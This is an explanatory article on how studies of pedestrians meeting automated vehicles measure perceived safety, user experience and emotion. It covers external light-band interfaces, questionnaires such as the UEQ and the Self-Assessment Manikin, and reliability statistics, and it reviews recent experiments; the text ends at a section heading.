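# Perceived safety, user experience and emotion in pedestrian studies of automated vehicles

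## What do studies ask pedestrians about automated vehicles, and why?

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself, so a pedestrian has no human driver to communicate with. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in human factors and interaction design have studied how pedestrians deal with AVs. They often stage an encounter and then ask the pedestrian how safe it felt, what the vehicle's signals were like to use, and what emotion it caused. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) covers 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 on how AVs communicate with people outside them. Pedestrians were the most studied group, with 424 publications, compared with 73 for drivers and 51 for cyclists.

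A pedestrian is waiting to cross a street with no crossing or traffic light when a car approaches with nobody in the driver's seat. With an ordinary car, she could look for a nod or a raised hand from the driver. Here she can go only by how the car moves and any lights or sounds its makers have added. She has a few seconds to judge whether the car will yield, which means slow or stop so that she can go first.

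### The light band and the vehicle's own motion

The added signals are external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, text, symbols, projections or sounds from which people outside a vehicle can learn what it is doing or will do. The standard example is a strip of light across the front of the car. *Multi-Modal eHMIs* (Dey, Senan and colleagues, 2024) tested a strip on the bumper that glows a steady cyan while the AV drives on. When the AV is going to yield, the whole strip dims and brightens smoothly at 0.75 Hz, or once every 1.3 seconds. It returns to a steady glow when the AV is about to set off again. Some form of light was the most common design in the 620 publications (163 of them), followed by screens (153), sound (44) and projections onto the road (37).

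The meaning of a pulsing cyan strip is not obvious, though. Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026), in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, compared a light band with three more elaborate designs that built on it. They emailed every participant a slide explaining the band three days before the session, sent it again the day before, and showed it again on arrival. Participants therefore knew what the pulse meant before the AV appeared, while someone meeting the AV on the street might not.

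Pedestrians need less teaching to interpret a vehicle's motion, because they already rely on it. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and human-driven vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and only about 4% of the drivers made a hand gesture. The researchers also questioned some of the pedestrians right after they crossed. Those in Leeds and Athens reported using information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, much more than information from the driver, and about half said they had used no information from the driver. An analysis of video from busy traffic, *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, also found explicit communication "rare to non-existent" and attributed a larger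 role to vehicle movement.

It is harder to establish how often pedestrians use eye contact than how often they use gestures. Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their observers' checklist because nobody could be sure of it from the roadside, but 27% of the pedestrians they questioned said they had used it to show that they wanted to cross. In *eHMI*, a review of external interfaces, Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021) say that pedestrians usually look to the driver before making a final decision. Perhaps both are right, and many people glance at the driver for confirmation after they have mostly decided from the vehicle's braking. The street observations come from roads with a limit of about 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues caution that drivers and pedestrians may signal to each other more where traffic is slower.

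All this bears on a long-running dispute over whether AVs need external interfaces at all. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) reports the argument that the missing driver leaves no gap in social communication to fill. It treats the car's own movement (braking, stopping, rocking back slightly) as the baseline for judging any added signal. But braking alone does not show whom the car is braking for. Lee, Sidorov and Madigan (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, studied this ambiguity in an experiment where the AV slowed either for the traffic ahead or for the pedestrian, which can look much the same from the kerb.

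Tran, Dey and Tomitsch ask when an interface helps, whom it helps and what form it should take, because they think it is a mistake to treat the dispute as a yes-or-no question. They expect an interface to matter more where a vehicle's motion leaves pedestrians unsure what it will do. One of their examples is the shared space, a street without kerbs, lanes or signals where pedestrians and vehicles mix at low speed. Pedestrians there have no marked crossing to use, and a vehicle already moving at walking pace has little speed to lose, so its slowing may be harder to notice.

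### Perceived safety, user experience and affect

Perceived safety is how safe a pedestrian says the encounter felt, and it can be very simple to measure. For example, Lee and colleagues asked people who had just crossed a real street how safe they had felt, with four possible answers from very unsafe to very safe.

User experience (UX) is a person's judgment of what a product is like to use, including its usefulness and appeal. In these studies, the product is usually the vehicle's external interface. Pedestrians are unusual users because they did not buy the interface or choose to switch it on, but researchers ask them to rate it much as they would ask someone to rate an app.

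Affect is the emotional state a person reports. Researchers in this field commonly describe it on three scales, which are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is), arousal (how intense it is, from calm to excited) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). The scales can vary separately. For example, a sudden bright light may raise arousal both in someone it delights and in someone it alarms. In one design that Wang and colleagues tested, the vehicle's whole body pulsed with blue light. Eight of the 25 participants found it assertive, often because it reminded them of emergency vehicles. Some felt less in control and thought the AV wanted them out of its way, when it was stopping for them.

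One reason studies ask pedestrians about their feelings and experiences is to help prevent collisions. Carmona and colleagues write that road safety must be the purpose of external interfaces, because a pedestrian who knows what the vehicle will do has less to guess at. Researchers cannot let a car hit people to find out which signal works best, so they ask pedestrians how safe they feel, which is easy to do without harm. The link to real collisions is weaker than this suggests. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch open their review with the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the first that an automated test vehicle caused, but they add that the causes were technical and procedural. The death is a reason to take encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles seriously, but it is little evidence that an external signal would have helped.

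Researchers also want to know whether the public will accept AVs. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, point out that mass deployment depends on the public as well as on technology and regulators, and most of the people who meet an AV on a given day will not be riding in it. Carmona and colleagues call better communication the only way to make pedestrians feel safe, which seems too strong because people in Leeds, Munich and Athens rarely signalled.

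Wang and colleagues are interested in the quality of public space. Cities build shared spaces so that people will linger, talk and play there as well as pass through. An AV that never endangers anyone can still spoil such a place if people find it unnerving or ugly. Asking only about safety would miss this, so the researchers also ask about appeal and pleasantness.

The experiment by Dey and colleagues gives a practical reason for not relying on behaviour alone. They compared the light band with a bell, a droning sound and combinations of these. Having some interface helped participants understand that the AV was yielding, but the type of interface made no measurable difference to their willingness to cross, so crossing data alone could not have guided a choice between the designs. Participants' opinions of the interfaces differed a good deal, however, and many found some of the combinations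 of light and sound overwhelming and unpleasant.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Actual safety is how likely the encounter is to end in a collision or a dangerous near miss. It depends on things the pedestrian can partly see, such as speed and distance, and on things she cannot see, such as whether the AV's sensors have detected her. So how safe she feels may not match her actual risk. Here are four versions of the encounter, with the same pedestrian on the same street.

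| | The encounter is safe | The encounter is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels safe** | The AV has detected her. The band pulses, the AV stops well short, and she crosses at ease. | The AV slows for a van ahead and the band pulses. She steps out, but the AV has not detected her and speeds up again. |
| **She feels unsafe** | The AV has detected her and will stop in time, but it brakes late and has no light band. She stays on the kerb, tense. | She is already in the road and the AV comes on without slowing. Frightened, she jumps back. |

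The mistakes in this table are not equally serious. A pedestrian who feels unsafe in front of an AV that will stop loses some time and comfort. One who feels safe in front of an AV that will not stop could be killed, because she lacks the fright that gets pedestrians out of the way (bottom right-hand cell). A signal that raises perceived safety therefore helps when the AV will stop (left-hand column) but may do harm when it will not (right-hand column).

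*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, and a driverless Waymo taxi stopped within 13 feet (about four metres) of her. The father says the car nearly ran her over, but Waymo says it would not have hit her. His account is good evidence of how the encounter felt, but it cannot settle how close the car came to hitting the child. To judge that, we would want to know the car's speed, when it began to brake, and what its sensors had registered when she fell.

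Experiments often include only safe encounters. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the AV approached at 2 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and always stopped about two metres from the participant, so every rating describes a safe encounter. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch reviewed 31 virtual reality studies from 2010 to 2020 and found five in which the AV slowed in every trial and 22 in which it might either yield or drive on. They cite a warning that when the AV always yields, participants may learn that it will stop for them and step straight into the road.

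### How researchers stage an encounter

In a video survey, participants watch clips of an approaching vehicle and indicate whether they would cross or how safe crossing would feel. Dey and colleagues showed each of their 29 participants 48 clips of a Toyota Prius, filmed from the kerb of an empty straight road with no junction or crossing, so that nobody would assume a right of way. Participants continuously indicated their willingness to cross as the car came closer. Online video surveys reach far more people. Kooijman, Dodou and de Winter used one with 1,434 participants to test how an interface's colour, position, message and activation distance affect the perceived safety of crossing.

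In a virtual reality study, participants wear a headset that shows a simulated street, and they either cross it or stand and react as a vehicle approaches. Wang and colleagues placed participants in a 360-degree video of a real pedestrian zone, where they thought aloud and filled in questionnaires after each design. Virtual reality is cheap compared with a working AV, easy to repeat exactly, and harmless. However, Tran, Parker and Tomitsch cite findings that people take more risks when nothing can injure them, and that in virtual reality they overestimate vehicle speeds and accept a shorter time before the vehicle would reach them. Most of the studies they reviewed also simplified the traffic, with one pedestrian facing one vehicle at a time in 29 of the 31.

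In a Wizard-of-Oz study, pedestrians encounter a real car that they believe is automated but that a hidden human drives. This keeps the weight and noise of a real vehicle without the cost of automating one. Early trials of this kind suggested that people interpret the motion of a supposedly driverless car much as they interpret that of any other car.

In a study with a real AV, the pedestrian decides whether to cross in front of a vehicle that actually drives itself. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) describes one in Japan with 20 participants. The AV took exactly eight seconds to reach the crossing point, where it would either stop or pass. The researchers checked this timing and a distance of 3.2 metres against walking speeds. At 0.5 m/s, the slowest pace in their pilot tests, a person covers that distance in 6.4 seconds. An experimenter held a remote emergency stop but never needed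 it. Researchers can also use a real vehicle to study more complex questions, such as how a light band and the vehicle's motion work in combination, which Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined in *From Visions to Reality*.

Results seem to depend on the study method. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch cite an earlier review reporting that virtual reality studies tend to find clear benefits from external interfaces, while studies with physical prototypes and Wizard-of-Oz cars give more mixed results. Only ten of the publications they coded looked at places where AVs were already operating or being tested on the road. They considered a meta-analysis but decided against it, partly because studies often used the same name for a measure but measured it in different ways.

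## Which questionnaires measure perceived safety, user experience and emotion?

Most questionnaires used in pedestrian studies come from other fields. The usual scale for perceived safety comes from robotics, the scales for user experience come from software design, and the one for emotion comes from psychology. Researchers have reworded some for a person standing at a kerb and left others unchanged.

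Many of these scales use semantic differentials, in which the respondent marks one of several points between two opposite words, such as unsafe and safe. The format works only if the words are opposites. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020), a study of a robot doing a cleaning task, a typing error gave six participants a scale from "inert" to "inactive" instead of "inert" to "interactive", and the researchers had to drop those answers.

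### Perceived safety

One common scale for perceived safety has four pairs of words:

- anxious / relaxed
- agitated / calm
- unsafe / safe
- timid / confident

Each pair of words is rated on a seven-point scale, from −3 for the first word to +3 for the second, and the score is the average of the four ratings. Wang and colleagues used this scale in their virtual shared space. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) used it in *eHMI for All* with 40 people who took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality.

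If a study reports only the average of these four items, two pedestrians can have the same score even though they disagree about whether the encounter was safe. Suppose one pedestrian was slightly tense as an AV approached but never agitated, thought it was safe to cross, and hesitated before stepping off the kerb. She marks +1 for anxious/relaxed, +2 for agitated/calm, +2 for unsafe/safe and −1 for timid/confident, so her score is (1 + 2 + 2 − 1) / 4 = +1. A second pedestrian, who enjoys risk, marks +2 for anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm and timid/confident, but −2 for unsafe/safe because he thinks the AV nearly failed to stop. His score is also (2 + 2 − 2 + 2) / 4 = +1.

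The scale is based on the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 so that robotics researchers could compare their results. The last of Godspeed's five sets of word pairs is meant to measure perceived safety. Respondents rate their own emotional state on three five-point scales, anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm and quiescent/surprised. The version for AVs keeps the first two pairs, replaces the third with unsafe/safe and timid/confident, and uses seven points. Adding unsafe/safe fills an obvious gap, since none of the original pairs mentions safety, but the other three pairs in the new version are about mood or boldness.

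*Integrating Perceptions* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.70 between anxious/relaxed ratings and the sense of safety in one group of people who worked around a robot. This is strong for questionnaire data, but the two ratings share only about half of their variation, so calm is an imperfect substitute for feeling safe. Some people were presumably tense for reasons other than danger, or relaxed in spite of it.

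Other researchers ask a single question, as Lee and colleagues did on the street. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) asked pedestrians "how safe did you feel in this encounter?" on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). In their Wizard-of-Oz study, the real driver steered a Volvo from the right-hand seat while a man at a dummy wheel on the left read a newspaper. In a first experiment with nine pedestrians, they had tried to infer perceived safety from people's emotions and willingness to cross. They dropped the emotion questionnaire from the second experiment because it measured safety only indirectly and was too slow for a study in which each of the 24 pedestrians went through 17 encounters in about 20 minutes.

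A small change of wording can change what a single question measures. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022), 149 people watched short videos of an approaching AV and rated from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) whether, for their personal safety, they "found the behavior of the vehicle to be safety-enhancing". Participants were judging the vehicle's behavior, whereas the question in the Volvo study was about the pedestrian's own feeling. A low rating could mean that the vehicle seemed dangerous, but someone who felt perfectly safe waiting on the kerb while the AV drove past might also give a low rating because the vehicle did nothing to make them safer.

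At the end of the same study, participants rated a small AV and a bus-sized one on single adjectives, again from 1 to 7. They rated the larger vehicle clearly more dangerous (3.81 against 2.79) but the two almost equally safe (4.28 and 4.30). A semantic differential from dangerous to safe could not have recorded this result, because it puts both words on one scale. Perhaps people took "dangerous" to mean how much harm the vehicle could do and "safe" to mean how well it was likely to drive.

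*The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), developed for interactions with robots, has separate questions for such meanings. One version has 12 questions about the respondent's time with the robot: three about nervousness ("How nervous did you feel?"), three about physical harm ("How exposed to physical injury were you?"), three about how threatening the robot was, and three about how alert the respondent was. The four-pair scale for AVs has no question about injury. Separating nervousness from physical danger would be useful in pedestrian studies, because a person can know that a car could kill her and still feel at ease in front of it.

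### User experience

The User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ) consists of 26 semantic differentials, which are pairs of opposite words rated on a seven-point scale. Bettina Laugwitz, Theo Held and Martin Schrepp published it in 2008, mainly for software. The pairs belong to six scales and are shown here with the unfavourable word first.

| Scale | What it measures | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Overall impression of the product | annoying/enjoyable, bad/good, unlikable/pleasing, unpleasant/pleasant, unattractive/attractive, unfriendly/friendly |
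| Perspicuity | How easy the product is to get to know | not understandable/understandable, difficult to learn/easy to learn, complicated/easy, confusing/clear |
| Efficiency | Whether people can do the task without needless effort | slow/fast, inefficient/efficient, impractical/practical, cluttered/organized |
| Dependability | Whether the user feels in control | unpredictable/predictable, obstructive/supportive, not secure/secure, does not meet expectations/meets expectations |
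| Stimulation | How exciting and motivating the product is | inferior/valuable, boring/exciting, not interesting/interesting, demotivating/motivating |
| Novelty | How innovative and creative the product is | dull/creative, conventional/inventive, usual/leading edge, conservative/innovative |

The pairs appear in mixed order, with the favourable word sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so that people have to read each pair before they mark it. The researcher recodes the answers from −3 to +3, so that +3 is always the most favourable, and averages them within each scale. The questionnaire's developers treat averages between −0.8 and +0.8 as neutral. Perspicuity (how clear the product seems), efficiency and dependability make up pragmatic quality, which relates to the task. Stimulation and novelty make up hedonic quality, which covers how the product seems apart from the task.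 Attractiveness belongs to neither group.

The name of the UEQ's "attractiveness" scale is misleading, because only one of its six pairs is directly about looks. A plain light band could score well if people found it pleasant and friendly. The UEQ also overlaps slightly with the emotion and safety scales, because attractiveness includes the pair unpleasant/pleasant and dependability includes not secure/secure.

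Some of the pairs suit a vehicle's external interface badly. If a pedestrian marks a light band as "slow", she may mean that it pulses slowly, that it came on late or that the car took a long time to stop. The meaning of "fast" is clearer to a software user, who clicks something and waits for the result. Researchers can reduce the confusion by going through the questionnaire before participants first fill it in, as Wang and colleagues did.

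The short form, the UEQ-S, has eight of the 26 pairs. Four measure pragmatic quality (obstructive/supportive, complicated/easy, inefficient/efficient and confusing/clear) and four measure hedonic quality (boring/exciting, not interesting/interesting, conventional/inventive and usual/leading edge). It is convenient when people have to rate many encounters in a row. However, it has no attractiveness scale, so researchers who use only the short form cannot test whether attractive interfaces also feel safe. It also lacks the pair not secure/secure.

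AttrakDiff, an older questionnaire by Marc Hassenzahl and colleagues, uses the same division into pragmatic and hedonic quality. The full version has 28 word pairs. *Designing everyday automation with well-being in mind* (Klapperich, Uhde and Hassenzahl, 2020) compared coffee grinders using a ten-pair version, the AttrakDiff Mini. Its pragmatic pairs are simple/complicated, practical/impractical, predictable/unpredictable and clearly structured/confusing. Its hedonic pairs are stylish/tacky, premium/cheap, creative/unimaginative and captivating/dull. The last two pairs, good/bad and ugly/beautiful, are separate single items.

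The AttrakDiff Mini and the UEQ are similar, but their results are not interchangeable. Hedonic quality includes style and apparent price in the AttrakDiff Mini, while in the UEQ it is about excitement and novelty. An elegant but familiar light band might therefore score higher on hedonic quality in the AttrakDiff Mini. Unlike the attractiveness scale of the UEQ, the AttrakDiff Mini can also show whether people like an interface for its looks or for some other reason, because it rates beauty separately.

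### Affect

The Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM) has three rows of five simple human figures, which measure valence (pleasantness), arousal (intensity) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). The valence figures range from smiling to frowning, the arousal figures from wide awake, with a burst in the chest, to sleepy, and the dominance figures from tiny to very large. Respondents mark the figure in each row that best matches their state. In the nine-point version, which Wang and colleagues used, they can also mark the gaps between figures. Each row is scored separately because an average of pleasantness and intensity would be meaningless.

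Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang tested SAM in 1994 against an older set of 18 word pairs for the same three dimensions. The picture version needs only three marks, and people can use it without translating emotion words. Dominance is probably the hardest row to explain, since a large figure could suggest that the person feels powerful or that the situation is powerful. Dominance is still useful because it separates feelings that the other two dimensions would group together, such as anger and fear. Both are unpleasant and intense, but only an angry person feels dominant.

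Participants can also use SAM to rate the emotion they perceive in a robot or vehicle. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* (Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch, 2021) reviewed 25 articles on non-humanoid robots that express emotion. In five of them, participants used SAM to rate the emotion that the robot's movement, sound or face expressed. These ratings can be the opposite of participants' ratings of their own emotion. If an AV flashes red and lurches forward, a pedestrian may rate the vehicle's apparent emotion as highly dominant and her own dominance as very low. When a study reports "valence" or "dominance", readers need to check whose emotion the participants were rating.

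Another option is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which Klapperich and colleagues also used in their coffee research. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 20 adjectives, including "interested", "proud", "scared" and "irritable", describes them. PANAS gives more detail about unpleasant feelings than SAM does, but it lacks "calm" and "relaxed", which is a problem for pedestrian studies. Its positive words mostly describe energetic states, so an AV that leaves people feeling calm would get a low positive score.

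### Trust, acceptance, usability and workload

Researchers often add scales for related judgments, and Colley and colleagues used a fairly typical set. To measure trust, they asked participants to rate "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system" from 1 to 5. Both statements come from a questionnaire by Moritz Körber. Four more statements from it measured how understandable the AV was, and agreeing with two of those lowered the score. Lau and colleagues asked a narrower question, "How much would you trust the vehicle to stop for you?" The answer is close to a prediction about one encounter, and a person could trust a vehicle to stop this time without trusting the technology in general.

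Colley and colleagues measured acceptance with the van der Laan scale from 1997. Its nine word pairs give one score for usefulness (e.g. useful/useless) and another for satisfaction (e.g. pleasant/unpleasant), each normally from −2 to +2. They measured usability with the System Usability Scale, whose ten statements alternate between positive and negative. The researcher converts the answers to a score between 0 and 100, which is not a percentage. The average is about 68.

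Workload is the effort a task takes. The standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six parts. Colley and colleagues used only the part on mental demand, which participants rated from 1 to 20. For a pedestrian, mental demand is mainly the effort of working out what the AV will do.

Including the four safety pairs and a question about distractions, participants gave 31 ratings after each of their 18 encounters, or 558 ratings per person in a session of about 75 minutes. Each encounter lasted less than half a minute. Colley and colleagues checked whether answers drifted over the session and found no sign of it. Even so, the number of ratings may explain why researchers who need many encounters prefer single questions.

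### Cronbach's alpha

Before averaging several ratings into one score, researchers usually check that the ratings go together. The standard check is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with $k$ items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ (how much people differ on it) and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. If the answers to different items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. Now suppose that people differ from one another, but each person gives the same mark to every item. The variance of the totals is then $k$ times the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 1.

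Wang and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for the four safety pairs and 0.92 for attractiveness. The other UEQ scales ranged from 0.87 for perspicuity down to 0.70 for novelty and 0.67 for efficiency. If the items in a scale have similar variances, an alpha of 0.94 from four items implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between items, compared with only about 0.34 for efficiency. Ambiguous pairs such as slow/fast may partly explain the weaker correlation for efficiency.

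Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the items correlate at 0.5 on average, two of them give an alpha of 0.67, four give 0.80 and eight give 0.89, even though the items themselves are no better. Alpha also cannot show what a scale measures. The four safety pairs clearly have something in common, but alpha would be just as high if people used all four mainly to say how calm they were. Alpha cannot be calculated for a single question, so researchers have to check its reliability by asking the same people again after a similar encounter.

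### Ratings during the encounter

A pedestrian who rates an encounter afterwards has to combine everything she felt into one score, even though she may have felt alarm, doubt and then relief within ten seconds. She also knows by then that the AV stopped, which may influence her rating.

Continuous ratings can track how comfort changes during a drive. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants continuously rated their comfort during automated drives in which the vehicle drove either calmly or more dynamically, with or without a pedestrian in the scene. When the calm vehicle braked for the pedestrian, comfort dipped slightly, then generally rose once the vehicle had stopped. Some participants said the timely braking had increased their trust. A single rating at the end would probably have captured the rise but missed the dip.

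*User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2026) presents SAMotion, an app for rating emotions as they happen. It replaces SAM's five figures per row with three emojis, because choosing among five takes too long in a moving vehicle. The user taps an emoji for valence, arousal or dominance, and the app sends the answer to the vehicle's computer, which stores it with the driving data so that researchers can look up what the vehicle was doing at the time of each rating.

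To check the app, they showed film clips to 11 people, six of whom rated the clips with SAM and five with SAMotion. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.88 for valence, 0.71 for arousal and 0.90 for dominance. It is encouraging that two small groups put the clips in much the same order, but this modest test did not measure how precise one person's tap is in traffic.

The main field test had 32 participants, who rode in the front passenger seat of an automated Audi through city traffic in Germany with a safety operator on board. They entered their ratings on a tablet and wore a belt that recorded their breathing. The researchers took each person's ten fastest breathing rates and counted how many fell in each 25-metre stretch of the route. They did the same for the SAMotion ratings. The breathing peaks and the ratings clustered in similar places, but the ratings came shortly after the peaks,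 so even live ratings are slightly late. The delay is hard to measure this way, because a car at 30 km/h takes three seconds to cover 25 metres. Participants also gave almost no positive ratings, perhaps because they had no reason to pick up the tablet when the ride was smooth.

These participants were passengers, and the method would be harder to use with pedestrians. A passenger can safely look down at a screen, but a pedestrian who looks down to tap an emoji stops watching the car, which changes the encounter and, on a real road, makes it more dangerous. Schneider and colleagues left the app out of one of their studies because it would have made people turn their heads. A slider or button that works by touch alone is more practical for pedestrians, and Dey and colleagues continuously recorded people's willingness to cross while they watched video clips. But a single control can record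 only one measure at a time, so researchers must choose between perceived safety, willingness to cross and emotion.

### Skin conductance and heart rate

Measuring bodily signals does not require interrupting people. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, usually within a few seconds of something startling or exciting. It mainly indicates arousal, not valence. It is probably best used to mark the moment when something affected the person, which a questionnaire can then help explain. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* combined skin conductance with the vehicle's motion in a model that predicted comfort. In the same study, software that reads emotions from faces did not detect when people felt unsafe.

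Heart rate responds to effort as well as emotion, so a pedestrian who speeds up in front of an AV will have a faster pulse whether or not she is afraid. Schneider and colleagues used a smartwatch to measure heart rate in ten seated passengers, for whom this problem hardly arises. They found no significant link with the vehicle's behaviour or with affect, and they dropped the measure from later studies. With ten people, they could easily have missed a moderate link, so the result is better evidence about the practicality of a smartwatch than about heart rate in general.

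Breathing was a better measure in their studies, but it also needs interpretation. Some breathing peaks occurred where nothing notable was happening on the road. The researchers suspected that those passengers had been talking to the safety operator, so they recorded voices in the final study to check. Pedestrians who think aloud during an experiment would cause the same problem.

### One name for several measures

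"Perceived safety" can thus be an average rating on four word pairs, a rating of one's own feeling or a judgment of the vehicle's behavior. It can also be an attitude that someone holds without ever having seen an AV. For example, *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), which models what influences pedestrians' intention to cross in front of fully automated vehicles, defines "safety" as a combination of three beliefs: how risky the crossing would be, how safe the person generally feels around such vehicles, and whether crossing would feel more or less safe than in front of a human driver.

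Tran and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, partly because of differences like these. Researchers who pool results often divide each difference between two conditions by the spread of the ratings, so that they can compare results from a five-point scale with results from a seven-point one. The pooled figure would still mix feelings with attitudes and judgments of vehicles.

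Tran and colleagues had two further reasons for concluding that pooling the results would introduce bias. The settings ranged from virtual reality to trials on real roads, and many publications omitted effect sizes or reported only what participants had said. Of the 620 publications in their review, 67 were about methods, including proposals for standard test procedures and new physiological, behavioural and perceptual measures. But new measures add to the variety already in use unless other researchers adopt them.

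Perceived safety scores are hard to compare across studies, even after conversion to the same scale. In the study by Colley and colleagues, perceived safety averaged 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3 when the AV had an external interface. In the study by Lau and colleagues, it averaged 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the AV had a pulsing light band. Subtracting 4 converts the second score to 0.62 on the first scale, a full point lower. That difference cannot show which interface feels safer, because the studies used different questions and encounters. Colley and colleagues averaged ratings on four word pairs across three kinds of road user, and their AV always stopped. Lau and colleagues used one statement about the vehicle, and their AV did not yield in half of the videos with the pulsing band. A comparison between designs is much easier to trust when the same people rate them all in the same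 setting and with the same questions.

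## Which vehicle signals and movements make pedestrians feel safer and better?

In most experiments on external interfaces, each participant meets an AV several times, with and without a signal, and rates every encounter on the same scales. Researchers then compare the average ratings. People nearly always report feeling safer when a signal shows what the AV is about to do. It is less certain that they also find the encounter easier, more interesting or more pleasant, partly because many studies ask only about safety.

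### Several vehicles, projected paths and drones

On a two-lane street, an AV that stops in the near lane and signals that it is yielding can lead a pedestrian to step out while a car in the far lane drives on. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied this problem with 32 people who walked across a two-lane street in virtual reality. In one condition, the near AV projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped, regardless of what was happening in the far lane. In another, the vehicles shared information, and the near AV projected a red crossing that turned green only when the far lane was safe too. In a third, the AVs had no interface.

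Participants answered three questions about perceived safety on a five-point scale. Compared with no interface, the average was 0.32 points higher with the separate signals and 0.39 points higher with the interconnected ones. The difference between the two interfaces could easily be due to chance. Information about the far lane therefore added little to average perceived safety, perhaps because the red crossing was confusing. About half of the participants found it contradictory, because stripes on the road indicate a place to cross but red means stop.

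Each condition involved 96 crossings. Virtual vehicles hit participants 7 times with no interface, 10 times with the separate signals and 12 times with the interconnected ones. These differences were not statistically significant, so they do not show that the interfaces caused collisions, but the higher ratings did not reflect fewer collisions.

Tran and colleagues did not use a user experience questionnaire, so their results cannot show whether pragmatic or hedonic quality also rose. The closest measure they took was workload, which averaged 40 out of 100 with no interface, 38 with the interconnected signals and 33 with the separate ones. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

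In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that participants gave higher ratings for perceived safety, pragmatic quality and hedonic quality when AVs projected their paths onto the ground than when participants walked among several AVs without projections. The 18 participants walked through a virtual copy of a shared space on a university campus, among small AVs that moved at up to 10 km/h. Each projection was a cyan path that showed where the AV would go in the next three seconds.

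The three gains were not equally large. One way to compare gains on different scales is to divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. When the same $n$ people rate two conditions, the result is

$$d = \sqrt{F/n}$$

where $F$ is the test statistic that the researchers report. With $n = 18$ and $F$ values of 18.1, 15.1 and 7.7, the gain is about 1.0 for perceived safety, 0.9 for pragmatic quality and 0.65 for hedonic quality.

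The projection helped most with safety and practicality, which makes sense because without it, 15 of the 18 participants found it complicated to get around, and many could not tell whether a vehicle would yield. The effect on enjoyment was more mixed. One participant liked feeling that the path was reacting to them, but eight thought that pedestrians should have priority and felt that the paths invaded their space. The hedonic scores are also hard to interpret, because without projections there was no interface to rate. Participants may have rated the vehicles or the walk itself, which is more interesting with moving light on the floor.

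*Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (Zhang, Wang and Hoggenmüller, 2026) tested a crossing aid that was not attached to a vehicle, and the ratings diverged. Eighteen people watched a 360-degree film of a busy four-lane road and were asked to press a trigger when they would cross. A virtual drone either projected a green crossing area with a countdown onto the road or carried a screen with messages such as "safe to cross". The film showed ordinary traffic, so the study is only indirect evidence about AVs.

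Both drones raised perceived safety, which participants rated on word pairs from −3 to +3. Zhang and colleagues measured user experience with AttrakDiff, which rates overall attractiveness and, in its full version, divides hedonic quality into stimulation (how novel and exciting a product is) and identification (how well it suits the person's sense of self). Both drones scored higher than no aid on all three scales. The projecting drone scored highest on pragmatic quality, but they report no significant difference on that measure.

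This is puzzling, because the drones also reduced mental workload, and an aid that saves effort should seem practical. With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in pragmatic quality. Still, it suggests that people can find an aid reassuring and appealing without clearly rating it as more practical. One participant said they no longer needed to look left and right, which may not be a benefit on a four-lane road.

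*Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) reports the largest of these recent experiments, in which 40 people encountered AVs from both sides of a virtual shared space. The experiment compared a pulsing light band on the AV with an image that pedestrians would see through smart glasses, showing the AV's path and a white line where it would stop. Either signal made participants feel safer, made the AV easier to understand and lowered mental workload. The glasses worked better than the band, and using both together did not add to the workload.

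The results of Yue and colleagues and of Wilbrink and Oehl suggest that showing people where a vehicle will go helps. A pulsing light band indicates that the AV is yielding but not to whom, and this omission matters more when several people and vehicles share the space. However, the light band is more practical than smart glasses for now, because few pedestrians own the glasses.

### When two averages rise together

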